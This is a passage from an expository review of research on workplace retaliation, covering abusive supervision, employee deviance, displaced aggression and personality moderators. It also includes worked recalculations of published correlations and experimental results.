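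Survivors may also become ill. In *The Health Externalities of Downsizing*, Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer (2021) used Austrian administrative records to compare people who had survived a mass layoff with people who would survive one a few years later. The two groups are comparable because both worked for the same kind of company and kept their jobs through the layoff. Layoffs had lasting effects on survivors' mental and physical health, which Ahammer and colleagues attribute to fear for their own jobs. Some of the sick days that survivors take after a layoff are therefore probably due to illness rather than retaliation.

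## Abusive supervision and harmful behavior at work

A hostile boss can treat a worker unfairly every day and in person, whereas a pay cut or layoff is usually a single decision by executives whom most workers seldom meet. A worker with a hostile boss knows whom to blame, so researchers can more easily study whom people harm and why. But a boss may become hostile because a worker is already behaving badly, so cause and effect are harder to separate than in the studies of pay cuts.

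### What the abuse scale measures

*Consequences of abusive supervision* (Tepper, 2000) introduced the concept that researchers now use most often. Abusive supervision is a subordinate's perception that a supervisor is persistently hostile in words or manner, not counting physical contact. The supervisor's intentions don't matter, so a sales manager who mocks slow sellers because she thinks it motivates them can be as abusive, by this definition, as one who enjoys it.

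Tepper's 15-item questionnaire includes "My supervisor ridicules me" and items about a supervisor who puts the employee down in front of others or calls the employee's thoughts or feelings stupid. Only the employee answers it, so the score measures perception rather than observed conduct. Two employees may hear a manager ask "Did you even read this?" in the same meeting, and only one may call it ridicule. Martinko, Harvey and colleagues (2013) argue in *A review of abusive supervision research* that such differences between employees could account for much of the variation in reported abuse. They point to how people habitually explain events and to negative affectivity, a stable tendency to feel anger, anxiety and other distressing emotions.

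Measuring abuse through employees' reports is partly an advantage for a theory of retaliation, because people retaliate against what they believe happened. But it makes it harder to learn what supervisors' conduct does to employees. A cashier who has been stealing from the till may describe a deserved reprimand as ridicule, and a questionnaire would then link abuse with theft even though the manager had done nothing wrong.

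Tepper found that people who saw their supervisors as more abusive were more likely to quit. Those who stayed were less satisfied with their jobs and their lives, more distressed, and had more conflict between work and family. They also felt less attached and obliged to their employer, but more tied to the job by what they would lose if they left. An employee with a grudge who feels unable to leave has both a motive and an opportunity to retaliate. Tepper's results concern quitting, attitudes and well-being, but other studies connected abuse with harmful behavior.

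### Harm to the supervisor and harm to the organization

Mitchell and Ambrose (2007), in *Abusive Supervision And Workplace Deviance*, distinguished harm aimed at the supervisor, the organization, and other people at work. Abusive supervision was most strongly linked to harm aimed at the supervisor, especially among people who believe in returning harm for harm.

The simplest explanation is that employees retaliate against the person they blame. Park, Hoobler and colleagues tested this idea in *Abusive Supervision and Employee Deviance*, which combined 79 samples totaling about 22,000 people. Reported abuse was more closely related to perceived unfairness by the supervisor than by the organization. Employees tended to harm whichever one they saw as unfair, for example by swearing at the supervisor, or by taking the organization's property or claiming false expenses.

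Park and colleagues give two reasons why employees might harm the organization because of one abusive supervisor. Employees low in the hierarchy see little of how a company works, so they judge it by the supervisor who represents it, and they may blame it for keeping that person in charge. They may also be afraid to confront the supervisor, which fits Homans's point about people with less power. Suppose a manager mocks a clerk's accent, and the clerk puts a false taxi fare on her next expense claim. The false claim could be retaliation against the company, if she blames it for promoting him, or aggression displaced onto a safer target, if she blames only him but doesn't dare answer back.

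The strong link between abusive supervision and harm to the supervisor may also be partly due to how they are measured. When a boss and an employee shout at each other, the boss's shouting counts as abuse and the employee's as harm to the supervisor, so one quarrel raises both scores no matter who started it. Stealing office supplies doesn't raise both scores in this way.

By contrast, almost nobody in Greenberg's experiment with the bowl of pennies took extra money that they thought belonged to the managers running the survey. Those managers had offered poor pay but had not insulted anyone. Stealing from someone is also more serious than being rude to them, so people who won't steal from a supervisor may still be willing to ignore or swear at one.

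### The size of the link

*Abusive Supervision* (Mackey et al., 2017) combined the available studies and corrected the correlations for measurement error. Careless or inconsistent answers make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, which run from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If abuse and harmful behavior correlate at .35, and the questionnaires have reliabilities of .90 and .80, the corrected figure is .35 ÷ √(.90 × .80), or .41. The share of variation the two have in common rises from 12% to 17%. The correction deals only with random error, and it enlarges the bias from a bad mood that affects both sets of answers.

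Mackey and colleagues found that reported abuse was associated with worse outcomes of every kind they examined, but the strength of the associations depended on study design. Later estimates also differ. Liang, Nishioka and colleagues' corrected correlation of .51 amounts to 26% of the variation. Li, Yin and colleagues included only studies that measured leadership before its supposed effects in *Are Bad Leaders Indeed Bad for Employees?* (2023). They examined destructive leadership, a broader category that includes abusive supervision, bullying, incivility and similar conduct by bosses. In 37 samples with about 8,200 people, destructive leadership correlated .35 with counterproductive behavior, or .38 after correction, which is about 15% of the variation.

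A correlation of .38 is large enough to matter but leaves many exceptions. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 62% of the more abused half of employees would also be in the half that does more harm.

### Separating surveys in time

Many researchers now measure abuse and misconduct weeks or months apart. In a typical recent study, *The impact of abusive supervision on employee counterproductive work behavior*, Li and Xu (2025) surveyed employees of eight companies in China three times. The first survey asked about abuse, the second about emotional exhaustion and attempts to win the supervisor's favor, and the third about counterproductive behavior. Abused employees reported more counterproductive behavior. Exhausted employees also reported more of it, while those who tried to win their supervisor's favor reported less. *Why Abusive Supervision Impacts Employee OCB and CWB* (2019) compares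 exhaustion with other explanations for the link between abuse and counterproductive behavior.

Li and Xu conclude that abusive supervision directly increases counterproductive behavior, but their design cannot establish this. They asked about misconduct only in the last survey, so they cannot tell whether an employee started stealing before or after the first one. Of the 350 people who took the first survey, 198 were in the final sample, and Tepper's result about quitting suggests that some of the most abused employees may have dropped out. The researchers also relied on convenience sampling and personal referrals, and half of the participants had less than a year of work experience, so the results may not apply to employees who have put up with the same boss for ten years.

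### Cross-lagged analysis

A cross-lagged analysis addresses the first of these problems by measuring abuse and misconduct at both times. Suppose a researcher asks employees in January and again in June how abusive their boss is and how many overlong breaks they take each week. Two employees both took four such breaks in January, but only one had an abusive boss. If that employee takes six in June and the other still takes four, earlier abuse predicts an increase in misconduct. The researcher also tests the reverse. Two other employees had equally abusive bosses in January, but one took more overlong breaks. If that employee's boss is more abusive than the other's in June, earlier misconduct predicts an increase in abuse.

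Li and colleagues applied this method to pooled results on destructive leadership and negative behavior, which included avoidance, silence and resistance as well as counterproductive behavior. They reported that earlier destructive leadership did not significantly predict later negative behavior after controlling for earlier behavior. The estimated effect was .043 standard deviations of behavior for each standard deviation of leadership (p = .39). Earlier negative behavior did predict later destructive leadership, with an effect of .129 (p = .015).

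Research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) had already found the same pattern. In a survey that was repeated with the same participants after 20 months, harm to the organization predicted later abuse, but abuse did not predict later harm. However, Li and colleagues also cite a six-wave survey in which abuse and harmful behavior toward the supervisor each predicted the other.

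Employee misconduct could come before abusive supervision for several reasons. Some supervisors may lose patience with an employee who keeps turning up late and humiliate them. An employee may also start to describe a boss differently even if the boss's behavior hasn't changed. Li and colleagues note that people may blame a supervisor for their own bad behavior, and that employees may call a manager toxic for making necessary changes. A bad year for the company could also make everyone behave worse. Li and colleagues stress that their result does not prove cause and effect or mean that employees are to blame for having destructive bosses.

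### Checking the reversed result

Readers can check the result by hand using the correlations that Li and colleagues published. In the first survey, destructive leadership and negative behavior correlated at .303. Between the first and second surveys, behavior correlated with itself at .617 and leadership at .651. If earlier leadership were related to later behavior only because it correlates with earlier behavior, which persists, their correlation would be about .303 × .617. The table compares the expected and actual correlations in both directions, from earlier leadership to later behavior and from earlier behavior to later leadership.

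| Relationship over time | Actual correlation | Expected from persistence alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leadership and later behavior | .298 | .303 × .617 = .187 | .111 |
| Earlier behavior and later leadership | .309 | .303 × .651 = .197 | .112 |

Dividing each difference by 1 − .303² gives the effect that a standard cross-lagged analysis would produce, which is .12 in both directions. That is close to the published effect of behavior on leadership (.129), but nearly three times the published effect of leadership on behavior (.043).

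The calculation gives the published .043, within rounding, if it also holds constant how destructive the boss was in the second survey. The same extra step reproduces the published results for a separate analysis of employees' attitudes, so the model probably included it. The step makes a large difference because a boss who is abusive in January is usually still abusive in June, and comparing only employees whose bosses are equally abusive in June removes much of the influence that January's abuse could have had. The calculation for the opposite direction doesn't include this step.

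The published correlations are therefore better evidence that abuse and misconduct predict each other about equally than that misconduct comes first. Even the published figures don't clearly favor one direction, because the margin of error around .043 runs from about −.06 to .14, which includes .129. The estimates also depend on few studies. The correlation between earlier leadership and later behavior comes from 63 samples, but each of the others comes from only 14 or 15, because most researchers, like Li and Xu, did not measure everything in every survey.

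### Time lags and long-standing abuse

The timing of the surveys is another reason to doubt that abuse has no effect. In the studies that Li and colleagues combined, the average gap between surveys was 17.5 weeks, and the shortest was one week. An employee whose supervisor berates them in the morning might hide in the stockroom until lunch and then work as usual. A survey four months later wouldn't show this change in behavior. Reactions can be that fast. The library workers in the experiment by Kube and colleagues responded to their pay cut within 90 minutes.

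Li and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with longer and shorter gaps between measurements, so another few weeks would be less likely to change the result. But this gives little evidence about what happens within an afternoon. To find out, researchers would have to ask employees about their boss and their own conduct several times a day, or watch them.

Cross-lagged analysis can also miss an effect that has already happened. Suppose an employee started taking long breaks two years ago because of an abusive boss, and has taken four a week ever since. Surveys in January and June would record the same number of breaks. Because the analysis controls for the January figure, it would treat the breaks as an existing habit and attribute none of them to the boss. It can also miss an effect in the opposite direction, such as when a boss turned hostile years ago in response to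 an employee who had been unreliable from the start. When bosses and employees have worked together for a long time, surveys like these mostly show recent changes, not how the trouble began.

### Experiments on abuse and retaliation

Researchers cannot randomly assign employees to prolonged abuse, but they can ask people to remember or imagine an abusive boss, or have someone treat them rudely for a few minutes. Such experiments can show that mistreatment causes a reaction, but they are less informative about abusive supervision in Tepper's sense, which must be persistent and come from someone with power over the employee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion conflicts with earlier research, including experiments, in which hostile leadership preceded harmful behavior.

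The best-known experiments in this area tested how retaliation affects the person who retaliates. In *Righting a wrong*, Liang, Brown and colleagues (2018) varied whether participants recalled being abused by a supervisor, such as being yelled at or ridiculed, and whether they could retaliate. One study had 195 full-time workers in the United States and Canada and the other had 150 business students, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's *Study: Voodoo dolls help employees pinpoint problem bosses*. To retaliate, participants labeled an online voodoo doll with the supervisor's initials and attacked it with virtual pins, pliers and candles.

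The Cord's *Laurier professor researches the role of voodoo dolls in the workplace* describes an experiment with three groups. One group recalled abuse and had one minute to attack a voodoo doll. A second group also recalled abuse, but traced the doll's outline and labeled it as nobody. A third group provided a baseline for how fairly treated people felt. Those who attacked the doll felt a greater sense of justice than those who recalled abuse but did not attack it.

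This supports the idea that people retaliate to restore fairness, because hurting a symbol of the boss made the mistreatment feel less unjust even though the boss never knew. However, the second group's doll stood for nobody and they only traced it, so either difference could explain the result. Attacking any doll might relieve anger, and people who feel better may judge their treatment more kindly. A group that stabbed a doll that stood for nobody would have shown whether the target mattered. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

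If retaliation restores a sense of justice, the employees who have retaliated most may later report less injustice than they felt at the time. A survey that measures injustice and retaliation on the same day would then underestimate how much injustice contributed to the retaliation. This could be one reason why perceived injustice explained so little in the meta-analysis by Liang, Nishioka and colleagues, although nobody seems to have tested it.

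Improbable Research's *Retaliation on a voodoo doll (symbolizing an abusive supervisor) restores justice* (2018) quotes the doll study's suggestion that retaliation may benefit the whole organization, because employees who feel fairly treated perform better and have greater well-being. The researchers also call retaliation dysfunctional and say that organizations should discourage it. Using a doll makes the benefits look larger than they would be in an office, because a doll can't respond, report anyone or lose money. If an employee instead deletes a supervisor's files, coworkers may lose a week of work, and the supervisor has a new reason to be hostile.

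The experiments also don't show that people who attack a doll are less likely to retaliate later. They might consider the matter closed, or they might enjoy the revenge and want more. Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business accepts that the doll can bring immediate relief but does not recommend it. There is no evidence that it works better in the long run than forgiving the supervisor, trying to learn from the experience or becoming a less attractive target.

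## Displaced aggression toward people who did no wrong

Displaced aggression is harm directed at someone other than the person who caused the anger. An employee who is angry with a boss may take it out on a junior colleague or on family at home. The drivers who bought Decatur's defective tires also suffered from someone else's dispute, but probably nobody was taking anger out on them.

Displaced aggression is hard to reconcile with the view that people do harm to restore justice, because shouting at a spouse doesn't punish the boss or recover a lost bonus.

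### Why anger might find a new target

In the usual example of displaced aggression, a man says nothing when his boss berates him because he fears losing his job. Hours later, he kicks his dog when it barks at him at home. The idea became prominent with *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), in which John Dollard and four colleagues argued that frustration leads to aggression. According to Lagios, Restubog and colleagues in *A Trickle-Out Model of Organizational Dehumanization and Displaced Aggression*, Dollard's group expected people to hold back from attacking the source of their frustration when it was absent, intangible (like bad weather), or able to hit back. People then turn on a substitute, usually a less powerful one.

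At work, the source of a perceived injustice is often absent, not a person, or too dangerous to retaliate against. The executive who froze everyone's pay may be in another city, a nurse may have lost a free weekend because of a scheduling program, and a supervisor can fire an employee who retaliates.

Interest in displaced aggression soon faded, and social psychology textbooks came to ignore it. Marcus-Newhall, Pedersen and colleagues (2000) revived the idea with a meta-analysis, *Displaced Aggression Is Alive and Well*. *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) reports that provocation increased aggression toward an innocent person by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average provoked person is more aggressive than about 71% of unprovoked people.

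Marcus-Newhall and colleagues found larger effects in unpleasant settings and when the new target resembled the provoker. The effect was smaller after severe provocations, perhaps because an ordinary stranger seems pleasant after a very nasty provoker. However, these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in other ways.

### How researchers study it in the laboratory

Researchers need one person to cause the anger and another to be available as a target. Bushman and colleagues' second experiment, with 385 students, is a good example:

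1. Each student hears that the study is about forming an impression of a partner, who doesn't actually exist.
2. The student solves word puzzles. For half the students the puzzles are hard, the music is loud, and the experimenter insults them three times over an intercom, ending with "Can't you follow directions?" The others get easy puzzles, soft music and no insults.
3. The student spends 20 minutes writing an essay, either about the study so far and the people in it, or about the layout of the campus. The first topic keeps the insults in mind and the second is a distraction.
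4. The partner's assessment of the student's puzzle answers arrives. It is either slightly critical or slightly friendly.
5. The student learns that the partner hates spicy food and decides how much hot sauce the partner must eat. A lid hides the amount from the experimenter.

The fourth step makes this a test of triggered displacement, in which a minor annoyance from the new target sets off the response. Older experiments usually left this step out, so their targets had done nothing. A partner who writes a lukewarm comment isn't entirely innocent, but any harm beyond what the comment would normally provoke must have another cause.

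The variances and covariances that Bushman and colleagues published show that students who had been dwelling on insults gave a critical partner about 3.1 grams more sauce than a friendly one. The difference was only 0.6 grams among insulted students who had written about the campus, and 0.7 grams or less among students who had not been insulted. The criticism therefore mattered mainly to people who were already brooding, and they also judged it more harshly. These figures exclude 38 students as outliers, including everyone who gave more than 25 grams, so they provide little evidence about the most aggressive people.

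Anger usually fades within 10 to 15 minutes, but dwelling on an insult can prolong its effects. In a third experiment, 93 students received a scathing assessment of an essay in the morning. The researchers told some of them to think about it during the day, because an evening partner would read it, and told the others to tear it up. Eight hours later, the students told to think about the assessment gave a mildly critical new partner louder and longer blasts of noise than the others did, by about half a standard deviation. A morning insult could therefore affect how someone behaves at home that evening.

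The target's identity also matters. Pedersen, Bushman and colleagues (2008), in *Kicking the (Barking) Dog Effect*, had 320 students write about abortion and then paired each with someone who agreed or disagreed with them. Students who had been both provoked and mildly criticized were less aggressive toward a partner who shared their view. Two further experiments found the same for members of the student's own group and for people the student liked. If this applies outside the laboratory, affection should partly protect families, but most people spend far more time with their families than with anyone they dislike.

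### From the boss to the family

Hoobler and Brass (2006), in *Abusive supervision and family undermining as displaced aggression*, studied 210 groups, each made up of a supervisor, a subordinate and a member of the subordinate's family. Subordinates described supervisors as more abusive when the supervisors reported that the organization had broken its promises to them, especially if those supervisors tended to assume that other people mean harm. Relatives of subordinates who reported more abuse also reported more anger and criticism at home.

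Because three people answered, one person's passing mood is unlikely to explain these links, but an employee's bad temper might. An irritable man may provoke his supervisor, exaggerate how badly the supervisor treats him and snap at his wife, which would produce the same correlations.

For *When Distress Hits Home*, Restubog, Scott and Zagenczyk (2011) surveyed 184 full-time employees three times and 188 restaurant workers twice. The participants were Filipino workers, according to Inquirer Business' *When work hits home* (2011). Abusive supervision and psychological distress were both related to mistreatment of a spouse, and the researchers treat distress as the link between the supervisor's abuse and the mistreatment at home. They also connected abusive supervision with workplaces where aggression was normal. Employees in such places may learn to be hostile without being especially angry.

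Lagios and colleagues started with supervisors who felt that their organization treated them as tools. They surveyed 184 groups of a supervisor, an employee and the employee's spouse in the Philippines, in four rounds a month apart, and 175 similar groups in Belgium, where another relative could take the spouse's place. In both countries, these supervisors' employees felt more undermined, for example because the supervisor belittled their ideas. Those employees' families reported more hostility at home and were less satisfied with the relationship.

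The effect shrinks at each step. In the Philippines, the standardized link between a supervisor's feeling of being used and undermining the employee was .41, and the link between that undermining and hostility at the employee's home was .26. Multiplying the two gives .11, so when a supervisor felt one standard deviation more used, hostility in the employee's home was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. In Belgium the links were .22 and .19, for a product of only .04. The Philippine analysis controlled for how easily employees get angry in general, which partly answers the objection about bad tempers.

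### Unfair pay and uninvolved coworkers

In *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, Grosch and Rau (2020) assigned unfairness at random. They had 252 students in Göttingen count zeros in tables of digits for eight minutes. In every session half the students earned nothing, a quarter earned €5 and a quarter €15, and only the rule for deciding who got which amount differed.

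Each student then received six €1 canteen vouchers. The researchers paired everyone who had earned nothing with someone who had earned money, and each could destroy any number of the other's vouchers at no cost and for no gain. Half the time, a computer replaced the decision with a random number, so victims couldn't be sure anyone had meant to harm them. The table covers only the students who earned nothing.

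| How pay was decided | Share who destroyed vouchers | Average number destroyed | Fairness of own pay, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half shut out at random, the rest competed | 50% | 1.80 | 3.45 |
| Everyone competed | 31% | 1.27 | 4.96 |
| Chance decided everything | 29% | about 0.9 | 3.74 |

(The 0.9 follows from the overall average of 1.33.)

The better-paid students had not made the rules, so this looks like displaced aggression. It may also be envy, since every possible victim had earned more and destroying vouchers narrowed the gap. Grosch and Rau reject envy as the main cause among the students who were shut out, because their dislike of earning less than others, measured separately, did not reliably predict how many vouchers they destroyed, though it did in the other two groups. But the correlation was .16 among those shut out and .28 where everyone competed, and with 40 to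 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. A better test would have let students choose between a well-paid victim and one who had earned nothing.

The fairness ratings are also puzzling, because students who lost out by pure chance thought their pay almost as unfair as shut-out students did, yet destroyed only about half as many vouchers. Grosch and Rau suggest that the shut-out students were also frustrated because effort could have paid off for others but not for them. The difference between shut-out students and the group where everyone competed is also uncertain, because it appears in comparison with losers who faced a €5 earner but not with those who faced a €15 earner.

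*Letting off Steam! Experimental Evidence on Displaced Aggression* (Wiederhold and Bühren, 2025), another recent experiment, found that a third of unfairly treated people punished co-players who were not responsible. In both studies, at least half the people with a grievance left the bystander alone.

### Displacement or something simpler?

*Disrupting the Chain of Displaced Aggression* (Lagios, Restubog and colleagues, 2025) reviews research going back to 1948 and finds that scholars still disagree about the basic principles of displaced aggression theory. This is partly because three simpler explanations also predict that mistreated people will mistreat others. They make different predictions about what happens to a bystander when the culprit is within reach.

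| Explanation | Why a bystander gets hurt | If the person can safely hit back at the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The bystander is a substitute for the culprit | The bystander should be safer |
| General bad mood | An upset person is unpleasant to everyone | The bystander is still at risk, unless hitting back improves the mood |
| Copying | The culprit has shown that hostility is normal or useful | The bystander is still at risk |
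| Weakened self-control | The person gives in to urges they would normally resist | The bystander is still at risk |

Reijntjes, Kamphuis and colleagues (2013), in *Too Calloused to Care*, tested this prediction with 175 Dutch boys aged about 13. Each boy posted a profile for a supposed online contest, and eight judges his own age commented on it. Some boys read mostly insults, such as "He seems sneaky", others read mostly neutral remarks, and a control group got no comments. The boys then decided whether to raise or cut other boys' standard €2 pay for taking part, by up to €2. About half of those who had received comments could set the pay of four judges and four uninvolved boys, while the rest could set the pay of uninvolved boys only.

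Strongly insulted boys who couldn't punish the judges had an average score of 2.22 for harm to uninvolved boys. Those who could punish the judges did so (2.97), but scored only 0.83 for harm to uninvolved boys, about the same as the control group (0.86). They had read the same kind of insults, so if boys were simply imitating the insults or taking a bad mood out on everyone, this group should have harmed uninvolved boys more. However, punishing the judges may have improved their mood. The judges and the uninvolved boys also appeared alternately on the screen, which may have made it hard to overlook that the uninvolved boys had done nothing wrong.

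In this experiment, strong insults led to more displaced aggression than mild ones, the opposite of what the meta-analysis found. The experiment is better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned the boys to receive strong or mild insults, but it covers only one kind of provocation and one age group.

The hot sauce experiment is also hard to explain as students copying the experimenter's rudeness. All the insulted students had heard the same rude experimenter, but only those who dwelt on the insult punished a critical partner much more. Weakened self-control could still explain the result, since brooding takes up attention.

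A bad mood doesn't fully explain Grosch and Rau's results either. After the vouchers, their students played a game in which one player decides whether to trust a partner, who can then return the favor or exploit that trust. Where half the students had been shut out of the competition for pay, 51% of first players trusted their partner, compared with 64% and 63% under the other two rules. But second players returned the favor about as often under all three rules (65%, 66% and 68%), whereas people in a generally hostile mood should have exploited their partners more often. These figures are only a rough test, though, because they include the students who had earned money.

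Emotion plays some part in displaced aggression. In *Generalized Negative Reciprocity in the Dictator Game* (Strang, Grote and colleagues, 2016), 92 women received a share of €25 from a stranger, in most cases only €5. Some then wrote the stranger a message, while others waited for three minutes. Each woman then divided €10 between herself and a third person. The median gift was €4.50 after writing and €3 after waiting, and happier women gave more. Writing reprimands the stranger as well as relieving the writer's feelings, so the result could reflect either displacement or a general bad mood. A manager could still let employees complain to the person responsible, since this takes little effort.

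Fear of the culprit is another test, because only displacement predicts that this fear will make things worse for bystanders. Lagios and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Don Fitz that manipulated it. Angry participants with no reason to be afraid made more severe attacks on the person who had provoked them, while frightened ones made more severe attacks on someone else. Similarly, in the Belgian survey, supervisors who felt used by their organization undermined their employees more only if they feared punishment for harming the organization. Employees reported very little undermining, with an average rating of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (every day). Lagios and colleagues also didn't measure whether the less fearful supervisors were harming the organization instead.

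A 2012 study by Mitchell and Ambrose found that employees with abusive supervisors were less likely to take the abuse out on coworkers if they feared the supervisor's retaliation. They may have learned that attacking a coworker also gets them into trouble. Subordinates and people at home are safer targets, because subordinates are less able to hit back and the boss seldom hears about what happens at home.

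Self-control and displacement may both help explain aggression toward people who did no wrong. *Sins of the Parents* (2012) found that supervisors whose families had belittled them in childhood were more abusive toward their own employees, and that this link was weaker among supervisors with more self-control. Learned hostility explains that link better than displaced anger does, because childhood treatment is not a recent provocation. But self-control could also help someone who has just been humiliated in a meeting. Of these studies, only the laboratory studies of strangers can distinguish displacement from other explanations with much confidence. The family surveys show that hostility at work and at home go together, but not how much of the hostility at home began as anger at the boss.

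## Who retaliates, and under what conditions

People often react differently to the same unfair treatment. In Grosch and Rau's study, half of the students whom the rules excluded from competing for pay destroyed a stranger's vouchers. In a 1998 chapter, Folger and Skarlicki compared employees to popcorn kernels heated by unfair treatment. Most pop sooner or later as the heat rises, but some pop early and others never do. Personality explains part of the difference. The situation also matters, because workers have less reason to retaliate when a manager could easily catch them or when they have somewhere to complain.

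### Negative affectivity and agreeableness

*Personality as a moderator in the relationship between fairness and retaliation* (Skarlicki, Folger and Tesluk, 1999) followed up the manufacturing plant study, in which unfair pay mattered mainly when procedures and personal treatment were also poor. It tested whether two personality traits, negative affectivity (proneness to distress) and agreeableness (the tendency to be kind, cooperative and forgiving), explain retaliation beyond what perceived fairness explains.

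Negative affectivity and agreeableness were both moderators, each in a three-way interaction with outcomes and personal treatment. According to the summary of this result in *Justice and personality* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2006), employees who considered both their outcomes and their treatment unfair were more likely to retaliate if they were high in negative affectivity or low in agreeableness.

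Unfairness increases retaliation more among employees high in negative affectivity, so the trait moderates the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a calm employee scores 1.4 on a retaliation scale from 1 to 5 when pay and treatment are both fair, and 1.5 when both are unfair. An employee high in negative affectivity scores 1.5 and 2.3. Unfairness adds 0.1 for the first employee and 0.8 for the second. If the second employee had scored 2.2 and 2.3, unfairness would add 0.1 for both, and the trait would go with more retaliation without changing the reaction to unfairness. Agreeableness also moderates the effect, but the increase is larger among employees low in that trait.

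Traits can also offset one another. Burns, Stewart and Gruys (2011), in *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as moderators of the relation*, studied neuroticism, which is nearly the same trait as negative affectivity. In three samples, neuroticism predicted counterproductive behavior less strongly among people who were also agreeable or conscientious.

### How the trait can distort surveys

Negative affectivity can also create a misleading link between injustice and misconduct. Someone who is often upset may remember more slights, judge them more harshly and admit to more bad behavior, whatever the employer did. In a field survey by Aquino, Grover and colleagues (*The effects of negative affectivity, hierarchical status, and self-determination on workplace victimization*), people high in negative affectivity more often saw themselves as victims of their coworkers. They may have been quicker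 to take offense, or their coworkers may have treated them worse.

The master's thesis *Antecedentes da Supervisão Abusiva* (Oliveira, 2017) combined 87 studies of 27,852 people to identify what correlates with reports of abusive supervision. Among subordinates' characteristics, negative affectivity, neuroticism and counterproductive behavior had the strongest links to these reports. Employees who were distressed or misbehaved were more likely to describe their boss as abusive.

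If negative affectivity correlates .40 with both reported injustice and reported misconduct, the two reports will correlate at .16 (.40 × .40) even if injustice never causes any misconduct. Researchers can remove much of this correlation by comparing people with similar levels of the trait. A false moderator effect is harder to rule out, because calm employees may score too close to "never" on misconduct for any reaction to show. The same problem arose with the well-treated employees at the manufacturing plant.

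*Job Stress, Incivility, and Counterproductive Work Behavior (CWB)* used coworkers' reports to check employees' accounts of their own misconduct. In the self-reports, incivility, conflict and other stressors were generally more strongly linked to misconduct among people high in negative affectivity, but only one of the tested moderator effects was significant in the coworkers' reports. The self-reports may have exaggerated the trait's role, or coworkers may have missed misconduct that distressed people commit in private.

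Another remedy is to have someone else describe the participant's personality. *Predicting workplace deviance from the interaction between organizational justice and personality* (Henle, 2001) surveyed 151 employed students about fairness and their own misconduct, and had a friend or relative of each student answer the personality questions. Impulsiveness and how far a person had absorbed society's rules each changed some of the links between injustice and misconduct. The students still reported both the injustice and the misconduct themselves, so their mood at the time could have affected both answers.

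Broad traits may also be less useful than narrow ones. Pletzer (2020) combined 29 estimates for a model with six broad personality traits and found that one narrow component, fairness, explained almost as much workplace deviance as all six traits together. But fairness here means a person's own reluctance to cheat or steal, so it is almost true by definition that people who score high on it steal less. The result does not show who reacts most strongly to injustice.

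### Personality and unfair treatment in an experiment

Random assignment is the best protection against these biases, because an anxious person is then as likely to be treated fairly as unfairly. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues told 238 students that about two thirds of them would earn $5 for a proofreading task. Each student filled in a personality questionnaire and then heard one of eight randomly assigned messages from the experimenter. In the worst version, he said that he had run out of time and graded only the last paragraph, that he did not "give a damn" whether the student got paid, and that he had decided not to pay.

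After a reading test, the experimenter asked the students not to keep the pens they had been using, because he was running low. He then left the room. Each student sat out of the others' sight beside a holder of expensive-looking pens.

Students took more pens after careless grading, especially when it came with rudeness or no pay. Neither neuroticism nor agreeableness significantly changed these reactions. Colquitt and colleagues note that six years had passed without another published test of how these broad traits interact with fairness. They suggest that other researchers may have run such tests, found nothing and not published the results.

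The experiment doesn't refute the 1999 result, because Skarlicki, Folger and Tesluk had found three-way interactions and this analysis tested only two-way interactions between a trait and one kind of unfairness. Theft was also rare, averaging 0.10 pens per student, or about 24 pens in all, which is very little data for detecting differences between personality types.

Colquitt and colleagues had more success with three traits they derived from theories of fairness. Cautious students reacted more strongly than risk-takers to careless grading and to rudeness, perhaps because taking a pen carried so little risk. Trusting students took more pens after rude treatment than suspicious students did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Students who described themselves as moral were no more or less likely than others to react by taking pens, but their reading scores depended more on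 whether they had received courtesy and pay. They may have considered slacking on a test a more acceptable protest than theft. Six of the 18 combinations of trait and unfairness in this analysis were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

### Negative reciprocity and the Dutch pension reform

A person's attitude to revenge predicts retaliation more directly than general moodiness does. Negative reciprocity is the tendency to return harm for harm, even when doing so also harms oneself. Scott and Colquitt (2007) examined a related idea, exchange ideology, which is how much people's effort depends on what their employer does for them. They asked 707 people how they would react to hypothetical cases of unfairness, though people may misjudge what they would do. The reactions depended on exchange ideology but not on sensitivity to being underpaid relative to others.

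*The impact of negatively reciprocal inclinations on worker behavior* (Montizaan, Dohmen and colleagues, 2015) examines a real loss of pension rights among Dutch public employees. In 2006, the government ended a tax break for early retirement schemes. Employees born before 1950 kept their old pension rights if they had worked in the public sector without interruption since 1997, and those born later lost them. A typical man born in 1950 who retired at 62 years and three months would get 64% of his pay instead of 70%, and would have to work another year and three months to get the full 70%. Public employers had advertised early retirement to recruits since the 1970s, so with the reform the government broke an informal promise to its own employees.

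In 2008, the researchers surveyed men born in 1949 and 1950. They left out women because few women in the older group had unbroken careers. To measure negative reciprocity, they had the men rate three statements about revenge from 1 to 5, such as whether they would offend someone who offended them. The men also rated how true it was that they sometimes had trouble motivating themselves at work. The main sample had 5,287 men. Average negative reciprocity was almost identical for the two birth years (2.74 and 2.73), so the reform had not made people more vengeful in general.

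The table shows the job motivation that the published estimates imply for men born right around the cutoff. Higher scores mean more motivation. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Negative reciprocity | Kept old pension rights | Lost old pension rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1.94, one standard deviation below average) | 3.51 | 3.48 | −0.02 |
| Average (2.73) | 3.42 | 3.26 | −0.16 |
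| High (3.52, one standard deviation above average) | 3.34 | 3.04 | −0.30 |

The reform hardly affected men with little desire for revenge. Its estimated effect on the most vengeful men was almost twice the average, though still modest on a five-point scale.

The comparison group also shows how much an ordinary survey, covering only the men who lost pension rights, could overstate the reform's effect. Among these men, the gap in motivation between the least and most vengeful is 0.44 points. The gap is 0.17 points among men who lost nothing, so nearly two fifths of the 0.44 points has nothing to do with the reform.

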